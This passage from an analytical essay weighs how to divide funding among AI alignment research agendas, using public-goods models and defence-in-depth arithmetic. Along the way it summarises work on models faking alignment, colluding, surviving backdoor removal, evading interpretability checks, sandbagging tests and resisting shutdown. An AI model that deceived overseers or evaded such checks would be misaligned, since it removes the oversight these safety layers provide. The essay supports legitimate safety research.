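Here g_i is contribution i, β_i is its weight, and ρ controls how easily one contribution can substitute for another. When ρ and all the weights are 1, G is the sum of the contributions. G approaches the smallest contribution as ρ falls towards −∞ and the largest as ρ rises towards ∞. The formula is undefined at ρ = 0, but near that point it behaves like a weighted product, in which a single zero makes the outcome zero.

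Cornes and Hartley studied how independent contributors would behave. A single allocator with a fixed budget has an easier problem. When ρ is below 1, moving money between agendas stops helping once β_i g_i^(ρ−1) is the same for all of them, so the best shares are proportional to β_i^(1/(1−ρ)). With two agendas weighted 3 and 1, the first agenda's share falls from 90% of the budget at ρ = ½ to 63% at ρ = −1, and approaches 50% as the rule approaches the weakest link. When ρ is above 1, the allocator should put the whole budget into one agenda.

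When ρ is below 1, the shares match those for the curves in the previous section. Maximizing G at ρ = ½, for instance, is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum of square roots. An allocator would therefore divide resources among agendas that can't replace one another in the same way as among agendas with fast-diminishing returns.

### From effort to the chance of success

Money spent on research buys only a chance of a result. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models this kind of uncertainty for computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's work. The probability that the system works is P(F(x₁, x₂)), where F combines two people's efforts, x₁ and x₂, and P turns the combined effort into a probability. Varian illustrates possible forms of F with a city's defences, whose strength may depend on the total labour put into a wall, the height of the wall's lowest point,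 or the height of the highest of several walls.

If F is the sum or the maximum of everyone's efforts, a planner should have the person with the lowest costs do all the work. If F is the minimum, the planner should ask everyone for equal effort, however much their costs differ, because any effort above the lowest is wasted.

In research, each agenda's funding determines its own chance of success before the results combine. This order matters most for the best-shot rule. A funder should back one agenda if only the largest effort counts, but if only the best result counts, the smaller effort still has some value because the larger one may fail. Hirshleifer's condition, a prize that anyone's effort might win, fits the version based on results better.

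In a small example, a budget of 4 units can be divided between two agendas that succeed or fail independently. Some agendas would not succeed at any level of effort, so the example assumes that the first is workable with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.2. Spending x units on a workable agenda produces a success with probability 1 − e^(−x), which is 63% for one unit, 86% for two and 98% for four.

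The curve is a convenient assumption, but others have used it for AI risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, writes the risk of extinction as

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, α is the effectiveness of spending, and N people each spend x. The favourite's chance of failure in the example, 0.4 + 0.6e^(−x), has exactly this form, with φ = 0.6. Jones's baseline for φ is 0.5, and the simulations draw it from the whole range between 0 and 1, which gives an idea of how little anyone knows about it. The model puts all spending into a single total, so it can help to decide how much to spend but not how to divide it.

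### When one success is enough

Suppose either agenda alone would solve the problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − [1 − 0.6(1 − e^(−x₁))] × [1 − 0.2(1 − e^(−x₂))]

Giving all 4 units to the favourite yields a 0.589 chance of success, while an equal split yields 0.602. Giving the favourite more money would hardly help, since it has a 40% chance of being unworkable however much it gets. Its fourth unit would raise the chance of success by only 0.019, compared with 0.054 if that unit went to the second agenda.

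The best split is about 2.9 and 1.1, which yields 0.625. There is a simple formula behind it:

x₁ − x₂ = ln[ (p₁/(1 − p₁)) ÷ (p₂/(1 − p₂)) ]

Each p is the chance that an agenda is workable. The favourite's odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and the other agenda's are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The ratio of these odds is 6, and its logarithm is about 1.79, so the favourite should get 1.79 units more than the other agenda. The budget does not appear in the formula. A funder with less than 1.79 units should spend all of it on the favourite, while a funder with 20 units should spend 10.9 on the favourite and 9.1 on the other, a nearly equal split. As a field grows richer, its best split under this rule therefore moves towards 1/N, even if nobody changes their mind about which agenda is better.

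At a budget of 4, an equal split would need about 17% more money to match the best split. Misjudging which agenda is stronger can do more harm than splitting equally. A funder who mistakenly gives 2.9 units to the weaker agenda gets 0.514, well below the 0.602 from an equal split. A funder choosing between an equal split and the 2.9–1.1 split should choose the uneven one only if its ranking is right at least 79% of the time.

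### When success takes both

Now suppose neither agenda is any use without the other. Score each result 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the outcome is the smaller of the two scores, which is the weakest-link rule applied to results. The chance of success is

0.6 × 0.2 × (1 − e^(−x₁)) × (1 − e^(−x₂))

Putting all the money on the favourite yields exactly zero. The equal split yields 0.090, and no other split does better. The 2.9–1.1 split, which was best when one success was enough, yields 0.076.

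The two workability probabilities appear only in the product 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which multiplies the result of every split by the same amount. Changing them to 0.9 and 0.01 would make success much less likely, but an equal split would still be best. If either agenda is unworkable, the money is wasted however the funder divides it, so the funder should choose the split that is best when both are workable.

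Errors in estimating the probabilities therefore don't affect the split. Whether the agendas tend to be workable together doesn't affect it either, since only the chance that both are workable enters the formula, and it multiplies everything. This is a stronger argument for equal shares than the one from finance, which depends on estimation error, because here a funder who knew both probabilities exactly would still split equally.

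The probabilities still affect how much to spend in total, since a 12% ceiling on success may justify a budget that a 1% ceiling doesn't. The funder also has to know which agendas are necessary. If the list also includes two useless agendas and each of the four gets one unit, the chance of success falls from 0.090 to 0.048. The result also depends on both necessary agendas having the same curve.

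| How the results combine | Equal split | All on the favourite | Best split | Result of the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the successes (expected number) | 0.692 | 0.589 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 0.706 |
| One success is enough | 0.602 | 0.589 | 2.9 and 1.1 | 0.625 |
| Success takes both | 0.090 | 0 | 2 and 2 | 0.090 |

Adding the successes gives a split that falls between those given by the other two rules. The best-shot rule favours the leading agenda more than addition does, because the second agenda's success is redundant whenever the first succeeds.

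A funder may not know whether alignment needs at least one agenda to succeed or needs two. The chance of at least one success plus the chance of two equals the sum of the agendas' separate chances, so a funder who thinks the two rules are equally likely should maximize that sum, and spend 2.5 and 1.5. Adding up the agendas, as an investor adds up returns, can therefore be right even for a funder who is sure that alignment doesn't work that way.

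### When one agenda moves faster

An investor who learns that one asset earns four times as much as another will want more of it. Suppose one agenda makes four times as much progress per unit of money as another, and the outcome depends on whichever is further behind. The slower agenda then needs four times as much money to keep level, so from a budget of 4 units it should get 3.2 and the faster one 0.8. Giving the faster agenda more because it is doing well would increase its lead without improving the outcome.

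In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, if agenda i progresses at speed a_i, its best share of funding is proportional to a_i^(ρ/(1−ρ)) for any ρ below 1. Faster agendas therefore get more money when ρ is positive and less when it is negative. At ρ = ½, an agenda four times as fast as its rival gets 80% of the money. At ρ = 0, speed makes no difference and each gets half. At ρ = −1 the faster agenda gets a third, and at the weakest-link extreme it gets a fifth. Two funders who agree about every agenda's rate of progress could move money in opposite directions if they disagree about ρ.

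The running example behaves similarly when success requires both agendas. If the first progresses at twice its original speed and the second at half, their chances of success, given that each is workable, are 1 − e^(−2x₁) and 1 − e^(−x₂/2). The best split is about 1.3 for the first and 2.7 for the second, which gives a 0.082 chance of success. An equal split gives 0.074, and swapping the two amounts gives 0.056.

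Some of this tilt arises because the fast agenda is almost finished after two units, so extra money adds little under any rule. A smaller budget separates this effect from the effect of the rule. With 0.6 units, a funder who adds up the successes should give everything to the fast agenda, while a funder who needs both agendas to succeed should give about 0.27 to the fast one and 0.33 to the slow one.

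Estimation error matters here too, because the funder has to judge the agendas' relative speeds. Speed may be easier to judge than workability, since a funder can see how far an agenda has come in the past three years. But the funder also has to know how much work remains, and people disagree about that almost as much as about whether the agenda can work at all.

### One solution, or several parts?

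People who think one success would be enough tend to see alignment as a problem that somebody might solve. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the best-shot rule to fundamental advances in fields such as formal verification, which aims to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification. Once one group has such a method, everyone else can use it. They conclude that resources should go to a few key technical challenges. The example suggests more caution about that conclusion, because if nobody knows which attempt will succeed, the best-shot rule supports giving the favourite a large share of the money, but usually not all of it.

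There may also be several independent ways to be safe. In the essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Carlsmith argues that people could plausibly get much of the benefit of superintelligent AI from large numbers of fast agents only somewhat smarter than humans, which he thinks would be notably safer. If so, no agenda for controlling a vastly superhuman agent is indispensable. *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023), a memo of points for discussion, lists reasons to run more agendas at once: the field has no settled framework and needs more plans, especially for the worst case, and short timelines may not leave existing teams enough time to try one thing after another.

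Supporters of neglected agendas sometimes argue that if 100 unexplored approaches each have an independent 1% chance of being crucial, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is. The arithmetic is right but ignores the resources each approach needs. Suppose each approach is workable with probability 0.01 and follows the curve in the running example. Dividing 4 units among all 100 gives less than a 4% chance of a success, against 59% from putting the 4 units into the favourite. Giving each of the 100 approaches 2 units would raise the chance to 58%, but that takes 200 units. Many long shots are worth funding when a first look at each one takes little work, but much less so when each needs years of work before anyone can tell whether it is workable.

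The best-shot rule also assumes that somebody can recognize the winner. According to a 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely to know it if they do. Suppose, in the running example, that both agendas deliver a finished technique, nobody can tell whether either works, and the developer can use only one. The developer would choose the favourite's. An equal split then gives only a 0.519 chance of success, the favourite's own chance with 2 units, because the second agenda adds value only if the developer can tell when to switch to it. Giving the favourite everything raises the chance to 0.589.

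A developer who can use both techniques at once doesn't have to choose between them. This is the idea behind layered defences, but Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that layers add no protection if they all fail under the same conditions.

Others think that safety has several parts and that a developer needs all of them. *The Checklist* (2024), by Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety group at Anthropic, lists the major goals that such a company would have to accomplish for the development of broadly superhuman AI to go well. If missing any of these goals is fatal, the list has a weakest-link structure. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* similarly describes several fronts on which the plan in its title could plausibly fail, though it still gives the plan a real chance. In that plan, research that people can check by experiment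 or formal proof comes first, and then helps them automate the conceptual research that is harder to check. A funder needs both stages to work but could hold back some of the money for the second until the first has made progress.

Nate Soares expects that at some point an AI system's capabilities will start to generalize very widely while its alignment will not, and that this will break many of the safety properties it had before. After reviewing a range of current research proposals, Soares concluded that the field neglects this problem. If that is right, an equal split among the existing agendas isn't safe, because it gives nothing to a necessary part and the product is zero. In that case, Krakovna's wish to cover every reasonable set of assumptions is a better guide than any rule for dividing money among the agendas that already have staff.

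Even complete and correct results may not add up to a safe system. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes ten papers, each giving evidence that its successor is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). If all ten rest on one unproven theory of how such agents behave, anyone who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident. Assembling results into an overall judgement is therefore a separate task that can fail, and a budget divided entirely among the agendas leaves it unfunded.

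*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) takes a position closer to the middle of the ρ scale. It divides alignment methods into behavioural ones, which examine a model's inputs and outputs, and representational ones, which examine its inner workings. Most efforts use only one kind, which leaves models more exposed to misalignment, so the paper calls for frameworks that combine the two. On this account, one kind of method alone provides some safety, but less than both together. That corresponds to a ρ between 0 and 1, since at 0 or below a missing part reduces the total to zero.

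The disagreement shrinks if the rule differs by level. Developers may need all of several parts, such as a way to detect bad behaviour and a way to train it out, but have several alternative methods for each. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses a best-shot rule within a single part. Five AI agents work in parallel on the same alignment failure for up to 48 hours and post their results to a shared leaderboard, and the best method wins. A separate evaluator scores every method on data the agents don't see, so the winner is easy to recognize. The title limits the result to "well-characterized" failures, for which the best-shot rule is probably safest to assume. The agents read the same survey and leaderboard, so their attempts are less independent than those of five separate teams would be.

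Suppose safety has two necessary parts, each with its own pair of agendas like those in the running example, and the budget is 8. Spending 4 units on each part, split 2.9 and 1.1 between its agendas, yields 0.625² = 0.39. Dividing the budget equally among all four agendas yields 0.36, funding only the favourite in each part yields 0.35, and spending everything on one part yields zero. The funder's main task is therefore to fund both parts. How the money is divided within each part matters much less.

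Splitting the budget equally among agendas does worse when the parts contain different numbers of agendas. Suppose one part has three alternative agendas and the other has one, all four are certain to be workable, and the budget is 4 units. Giving each agenda one unit puts 3 units into the first part and 1 into the second, for a success chance of 0.60. Giving each part two units raises the chance to 0.75. If success requires every part, a funder should apply 1/N to the parts, because applying it to the agendas gives the most money to whichever part has attracted the most competing approaches.

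To apply the weakest-link rule, people must agree on what the links are, and they may not even agree on the goal. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, compare three concepts of alignment, each with its own research programme, and argue that a realistic intervention can promote alignment in one sense while setting it back in another. Two funders who both accept the rule might therefore identify different links.

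The two-level structure seems to fit best, although nobody has tested it. It explains why both camps have convincing examples, and it makes the case for equal shares fairly strong between parts but weaker within them.

### Finding a solution and getting developers to apply it

Some claims that AI safety is a weakest-link problem are about developers and have little to do with research agendas. Blomquist and colleagues say that unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone, just as a disease can start in one country and spread to the rest. In the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave, who heads the non-profit FAR.AI, said that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model", particularly for misuse, because people with bad intentions will look for the most vulnerable one. Neither claim implies that every research agenda has to succeed, since one good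 technique might be enough if all developers use it.

Suppose an equal split between the agendas gives researchers a 0.602 probability of finding a solution, and five developers must each apply it, which each does independently with probability 0.9. The probability that researchers find a solution and all five developers apply it is 0.602 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.36. Finding the best split would raise this to 0.37, while raising each developer's probability from 0.9 to 0.95 would raise it to 0.47. With ten developers, each still at 0.9, it would fall to 0.21. Varian found more generally that weakest-link systems become less reliable as the number of people they depend on grows.

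Economic theory is mildly encouraging about whether each developer would choose to apply the safeguard, because in a weakest-link problem nobody can shirk and still enjoy the full benefit of everyone else's work. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the prediction that people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. That suggests funders are more likely to leave a best-shot breakthrough to one another than developers are to neglect a safeguard that everyone needs. But Cornes and Hartley show that weakest-link contributors can settle at any common level from zero up to the amount the least willing of them wants, so developers who expect each other to be careless have no reason to be careful.

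AI developers also gain by being careless. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses Paul Christiano's term "safety tax" for the extra cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equivalent unaligned one. It warns that a developer in a race may avoid the tax to get ahead, and subsidies for the more careful developer don't reliably help when its rivals care about safety nearly as much. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. Competition generally pushes those firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits, but the supplier may invest too little, because it isn't fully paid for the benefits its investment creates.

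The weakest-link rule applies less strictly when people can protect themselves. Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that a resident of Hirshleifer's island can build a dyke around their own land, including the side that faces the neighbour. On a square island with two residents, building separately takes the equivalent of five sides of dyke, while a shared dyke around the coast takes four. The careful resident pays more but no longer depends on the careless one. A government might likewise secure its own networks against badly made AI systems elsewhere, at a higher cost than if every developer had been careful. This kind of defence works against some cyberattacks, but it is hard to imagine it working against a system that escapes human control altogether.

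The need for adoption affects the split between agendas if one agenda's techniques would burden developers more than the other's. Gleave urged researchers to develop techniques that everyone would want to use because they make models better, as happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Suppose two agendas are equally likely to produce a technique, but each of five developers would independently adopt the first agenda's with probability 0.95 and the second's with probability 0.7. The probability that all five adopt the technique is then 0.77 for the first agenda and 0.17 for the second. If one agenda's success is enough, the split should favour the first. If both must succeed, the adoption probabilities multiply the value of every split by the same factor, so equal shares remain best.

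## Agendas that support, duplicate or undermine one another

Research agendas can affect one another directly. If interpretability researchers find a way to stop a model from recognizing tests, testing becomes more useful for everyone who tests models. Other agendas largely duplicate each other, and some hinder each other. Buying shares in a brewery, by contrast, doesn't change what a shipping company earns. The two companies' returns may be correlated, but neither depends on whether the investor owns the other company.

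### When one agenda makes another more valuable

Two activities are complementary if doing more of one raises the return from doing more of the other. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on organizations, takes this definition from the economists Milgrom and Roberts. Let V(x, y) be the value of spending x on one agenda and y on another. The agendas are complements if an extra unit of x adds more value when y is larger. For a smooth function, that means

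∂²V/∂x∂y > 0

If this quantity is negative, the agendas are substitutes. If it is zero, a funder can value each one separately. Markowitz's formula also has such a cross term, −γ times the covariance of the two assets, but only because the investor dislikes variance. This term disappears when γ is zero, whereas complementarity between agendas matters even to a funder who is indifferent to variance.

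Complementarity can spread a budget that would otherwise all go to one agenda. Suppose returns are constant, and the first agenda is worth 3 per unit and the second 1. Adding a term cxy for what the agendas do for each other makes the total value 3x + y + cxy. If c is positive and the budget is at least 2/c, the best split satisfies

x − y = 2/c

With 4 units to spend and c = 1, the funder should give 3 to the first agenda and 1 to the second. With c = 4, the split is 2.25 and 1.75. If c is negative, the funder should give everything to the first agenda.

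Kremer's O-ring model is a well-known example of strong complementarity. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned at the launch temperature. In the model, a product requires n tasks, with one worker on each. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that it keeps, on average, after that worker's task. Leaving out capital, expected output is

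nB × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is output per worker when nobody makes a mistake. The gain from improving one worker is proportional to the product of all the other q's, so it rises with everyone else's skill. With five tasks, raising one worker's q from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 5.9% of the product's full value if the other four workers are at 0.9, but only 0.6% if they are at 0.5. More workers can't make up for less skill, since two mediocre chefs don't add up to a good one.

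The weakest-link examples in the previous section multiplied chances of success in the same way, and there it was best to give each necessary agenda equal money. But Kremer asked who should work with whom, and found that the best workers end up together, because firms with skilled workers gain the most from hiring another. Suppose two research projects each have two tasks, and a funder has two researchers with a q of 0.9 and two with a q of 0.5. If the strong pair work together, the projects have success probabilities of 0.81 and 0.25, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.86. With one strong researcher on each project, both probabilities are 0.45 and that chance falls to 0.70. Spreading talent evenly therefore lowers the chance of success if one successful project is enough. If both projects must succeed, the arrangement makes no difference, because the chance of that is the product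 of the same four numbers either way.

Kremer also considered tasks done in sequence, where workers notice mistakes before the next stage begins. The most skilled people should then do the last stages, because a mistake there ruins more finished work. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and he did the face and hands. In alignment, the last stage might be deciding whether all the evidence about a system justifies deploying it. That task may need few people, but they should be among the most skilled.

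The evidence that real alignment agendas complement one another consists mostly of plausible examples. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that two AI systems in a debate could use interpretability tools to argue that the opponent is misleading the judge. If that works, progress in interpretability makes debate more valuable. Another example comes from testing, where a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in normal use, which makes the result hard to interpret. Researchers can suppress this awareness by changing the model's internal activity, and Nanda cites Anthropic's work on this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence on his team's change of direction.

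The same tools can also lose their value when developers use them in training. The DeepMind paper warns that a model trained against an interpretability method may learn to get around it, which makes the method untrustworthy for checking that model afterwards. Interpretability can therefore help or hinder another agenda, depending on how developers use it.

### Layers that fail together

Defence in depth means having several protections, so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. Safety engineers often picture the protections as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

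Dung and Mai use arithmetic to show the appeal of combining techniques. A single technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, the probability that all of them fail is 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰. That risk is a hundred million times smaller, even though each technique is ten times as likely to fail. But if the ten techniques always fail in the same circumstances, the risk stays at 10%.

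Even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit. Suppose a condition with a 1% probability defeats all ten techniques, and otherwise each fails independently about 9% of the time. Each technique still fails 10% of the time overall, but the chance that all ten fail is almost exactly 1%, the same as for the single better technique.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques to find out how much they have in common. Three can be added to developers' existing training methods at little expense: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a version in which an AI gives the feedback according to written principles (RLAIF), and weak-to-strong generalization. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

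The other four are more varied. They are debate, representation engineering, Scientist AI and iterated amplification. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns in a network's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then uses the combined result to train a stronger one.

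Dung and Mai asked which of seven failure modes each technique is prone to. A failure mode is a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of not providing safety. One of them, emergent misalignment, occurs when training a model on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in many unrelated situations.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
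|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't pay the safety tax | no | no | no | unclear | no | prone | prone |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | prone | prone | prone | prone | no | unclear | no |
| Models pretend to be aligned from early in training | prone | prone | prone | no | prone | no | no |
| AI systems collude | no | prone | prone | prone | no | unclear | no |
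| Emergent misalignment | prone | prone | prone | prone | no | no | no |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | prone | prone | prone | prone | no | no | no |
| Alignment training generalizes dangerously | prone | prone | prone | prone | prone | no | prone |

The entries are based on argument rather than experiment. RLHF, for instance, breaks down at very high capabilities because human raters can't reliably reward true statements when they can't tell which statements are true. Weak-to-strong generalization relies on each generation of models to supervise the next, so a sudden jump in capabilities could leave the supervisor too far behind. Debate needs a human judge who can follow the arguments, and Dung and Mai point out that a gorilla could not judge a debate between humans.

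The paper's table and text disagree in several places. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text describes it as possibly prone to both. For Scientist AI, the table marks extreme or sudden capability growth as unclear, while the text identifies it as a failure mode. One passage also describes representation engineering as not prone to dangerous generalization, although the table and the main discussion of the technique both treat this as a central worry.

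These discrepancies affect the ranking. Dung and Mai name Scientist AI and iterated amplification as the techniques with the fewest failure modes, but if the text is right, iterated amplification has four, twice as many as representation engineering. A count of failure modes is also a poor measure of reliability, since a technique with one very likely failure mode could fail more often than a technique with five unlikely ones. Dung and Mai deliberately chose failure modes that might affect many techniques, so their selection somewhat exaggerates the overlap. They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which could supply quite different layers of defense.

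None of these discrepancies affects the similarity between RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have identical columns, and RLHF differs only on collusion, because its feedback comes directly from people. All three build on the same training process. Dung and Mai also cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave, remained after three layers of training: RLHF, training on good examples, and adversarial training (practice on hostile inputs).

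Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. In the table, debate resists deception and representation engineering resists everything else except dangerous generalization, which threatens both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them.

The table considers one condition at a time, however. Debate is vulnerable to collusion and representation engineering to early deception, so both agendas could fail if models deceive early and collude. If each condition had a 20% probability, the probability of both would be 4% if they were independent and 20% if models colluded exactly when they were deceptive. The second case seems closer to the truth, because models that hide their goals would clearly benefit from one another's help.

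Some layers may also be impossible to combine. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering all fit easily into current training. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, and Scientist AI needs new architectures and training methods. But a technique that can't be combined with the others may still be worth having in reserve, because developers would want another training method ready if models from the current process turned out to resist shutdown.

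### Paying for a different way of failing

A weaker technique can add more safety than a stronger one if its failures overlap less with those of the technique already in use. Suppose a developer has a technique that fails 10% of the time and can add one more. The first candidate fails only 5% of the time, but always when the existing technique also fails, so adding it leaves a 5% risk that both fail. The second fails 30% of the time, but independently of the existing technique, so adding it leaves a 3% risk.

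The same effect changes the best split of a research budget. Suppose three agendas are each workable with probability 0.4, and x units spent on a workable agenda succeed with probability 1 − e^(−x), as in the previous section. If the agendas are independent and one success is enough, splitting 4 units equally among them gives a 0.65 chance of success. If all three depend on one shared assumption, so that they are all workable or all unworkable, the chance is 0.39, the same as from giving all 4 units to one of them.

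A fourth agenda might depend on a different assumption, also with a probability of 0.4. An equal split among the four would then put 3 units behind the first assumption and 1 behind the second, for a 0.54 chance of success. Putting 2 units behind each assumption would raise that chance to 0.57. Even if the fourth agenda's probability were only 0.25, making it the least likely to work, the best split would give it 1.65 units, more than twice the 0.78 that each of the other three would get.

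To use this result, a funder has to know which agendas share an assumption, but rough groupings may be enough. A funder can see without precise estimates that three ways of fine-tuning on feedback have more in common with one another than with Scientist AI. The funder could then split the money equally among groups, as with the necessary parts in the previous section, though someone still has to decide which agendas belong together.

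Unlike an ordinary investor, a funder can also pay for research on the shared cause of failure. In the example with ten layers and a 1% common weakness, adding an eleventh layer with the same weakness would barely reduce the risk, while halving the probability of the common weakness would halve it. Dung and Mai similarly regard generalization as one of the most pressing research areas because six of the seven techniques they examine are vulnerable to generalization failures.

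Several agendas also overlap less visibly because they use one AI system to judge or supervise another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and suggests that an unusual architecture may not be enough to prevent this. Techniques that look independent today could become less so if they all come to rely on similar AI judges.

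A test of legal knowledge shows how much shared errors can matter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select it.

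### Layers against an adversary

Independent failures are a reasonable model of accidents, but not of attacks by an adversary who looks for weaknesses. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that an intelligent attacker can test each layer and aim at its weakest point. Above some level of ability, the attacker can get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. For example, adding more consumer antivirus software and firewalls will not stop a government that has unpublished ways into the underlying system.

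Against such an opponent, the ten weak layers in Dung and Mai's example lose their hundred-million-fold advantage over a single layer that lets through 1% of attempts. Suppose each attempt on a weak layer succeeds with probability 0.1, and the attacker can see which layer stopped it and keep whatever worked on the earlier ones. Each weak layer then takes ten attempts on average, so all ten take 100, the same average as the single layer.

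If the first failed attempt alerts the defenders and they shut the attacker out, the attacker has to get through all ten layers on the first try, and the probability returns to 10⁻¹⁰. Layers are therefore worth much more when developers watch for failed attempts and when an attacker learns little from them. OscarD accepts that a weak layer can help by raising an alarm or causing a delay, and that layers with uncorrelated weaknesses still help. Monitoring complements the other layers in the formal sense, since it raises the value of each one.

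An attacker may also defeat every layer below a certain strength. In that case only the strongest layer matters, which is the best-shot rule applied to effort, and the whole budget should go into that layer. A funder with a fixed budget can add another layer only by taking money from the strongest one. Safety engineers might reply that extra barriers are meant to supplement a good one, never to replace it, which is sensible advice when money is plentiful.

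Adding layers also adds interactions between them, which makes the whole system harder to reason about and gives an attacker more places to look for weaknesses. For a superintelligent system, OscarD would prefer one strong and fairly simple argument for its safety to many weaker ones, but admits that strong, simple arguments are hard to find. The preference is reasonable, but a funder still has reason to support several agendas if nobody knows which one could produce such an argument.

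### Techniques that undo one another

Some defences weaken others. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Defenses at Odds*, using six small language models with one to eight billion parameters and six defences, two each against harmful answers, leaks of private information and stereotyping. They tested every pair of defences aimed at different problems on each model, applying them in both orders, which gave 144 combinations.

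In 57 of the combinations, the second defence reduced the problem it targeted but made the first problem worse again. Meng and colleagues found that when a form of adversarial training followed a defence against stereotyping, it reversed between 19% and 72% of the earlier improvement in all 12 cases. Other combinations strengthened the first defence.

The effect of combining defences depended on their order and on the model. In the smallest Llama model, one privacy defence reversed 31% of a safety defence's improvement when applied second, but when the safety defence was applied second, it slightly improved privacy. A different privacy defence reversed 70% of the same safety defence's improvement in the smaller Gemma model but added to that improvement in the larger one. Each combination was trained only once, so the figure of 57 isn't a reliable estimate of how common conflicts are. However,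 *Amulet* (2025), a software library for studying such side effects, cites earlier findings that adversarial training can make models more vulnerable to privacy attacks and less fair.

When two techniques clash, a developer can still use either one alone, so the clash makes them substitutes. Researchers may also be able to reconcile them. In six of the conflicting combinations, Meng and colleagues reduced the loss by penalizing changes inside the model that opposed the earlier defence, and the second defence still worked.

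These interactions add to the estimation error. Ten agendas have 45 correlations but 90 ordered interactions, and the experiments suggest that each interaction could change from model to model. A funder who calculated a precise split from 90 guesses would repeat the optimizer's mistake. It seems better to act on a few large interactions whose direction is clear and ignore the rest.

Some agendas conflict because people disagree about what alignment is for. Jha and colleagues distinguish three aims: AI systems that reliably do their assigned tasks, systems that don't worsen harmful social trends, and systems that don't take control from humans. Reducing the false statements that language models make serves the first two aims. But it can also make the systems more competent, so people worried about a takeover may object to it unless it comes with specific countermeasures. Similarly, greater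 awareness of its own situation could help a model avoid ordinary mistakes, but it could also help a misaligned model deceive its overseers or deliberately underperform on tests.

Jha and colleagues doubt that these aims are broadly complementary, and say they have found no positive argument in the literature that they are. They agree that some projects, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serve several of the aims. Their own case for conflict is also largely conceptual, so the aims may rarely conflict in practice. They propose measuring how often work on false statements increases the abilities a deceptive model would need, but no one has done this yet, and the size of the conflict is unknown.

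If an agenda does more harm than good by a funder's own standard, its best share is zero. The funder can't sell it short to offset someone else's support, and an equal (1/N) split would give it as much as every other agenda. Funders who want to split equally therefore need to screen out harmful agendas first, and people with different aims will disagree about which agendas are harmful.

### Alignment work that raises the risk

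Even funders who share an aim can support work that sets it back. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), which appeared when governments were beginning to fund alignment research, describes four ways this could happen. In one, techniques that make models safer also make them more useful, as they often do, and this brings in money for building more capable models. The paper's example is RLHF, which made GPT-4 more useful and probably more profitable. Interpretability research can also improve capabilities, since at least one group of researchers credited it with inspiring a method for handling longer texts. Guest and colleagues thought such accidental discoveries would matter little, because so many people were already trying to improve capabilities on purpose.

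Alignment work can also create a false sense of security. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved so badly that it drew public attention to the alignment problem. Guest and colleagues suggested that Microsoft could have used existing techniques to make the chatbot behave better, but that the world may be better off because it didn't. Those techniques might not have worked on more capable systems, and people would have had less warning. Success in one layer can thus reduce the effort people put into the others.

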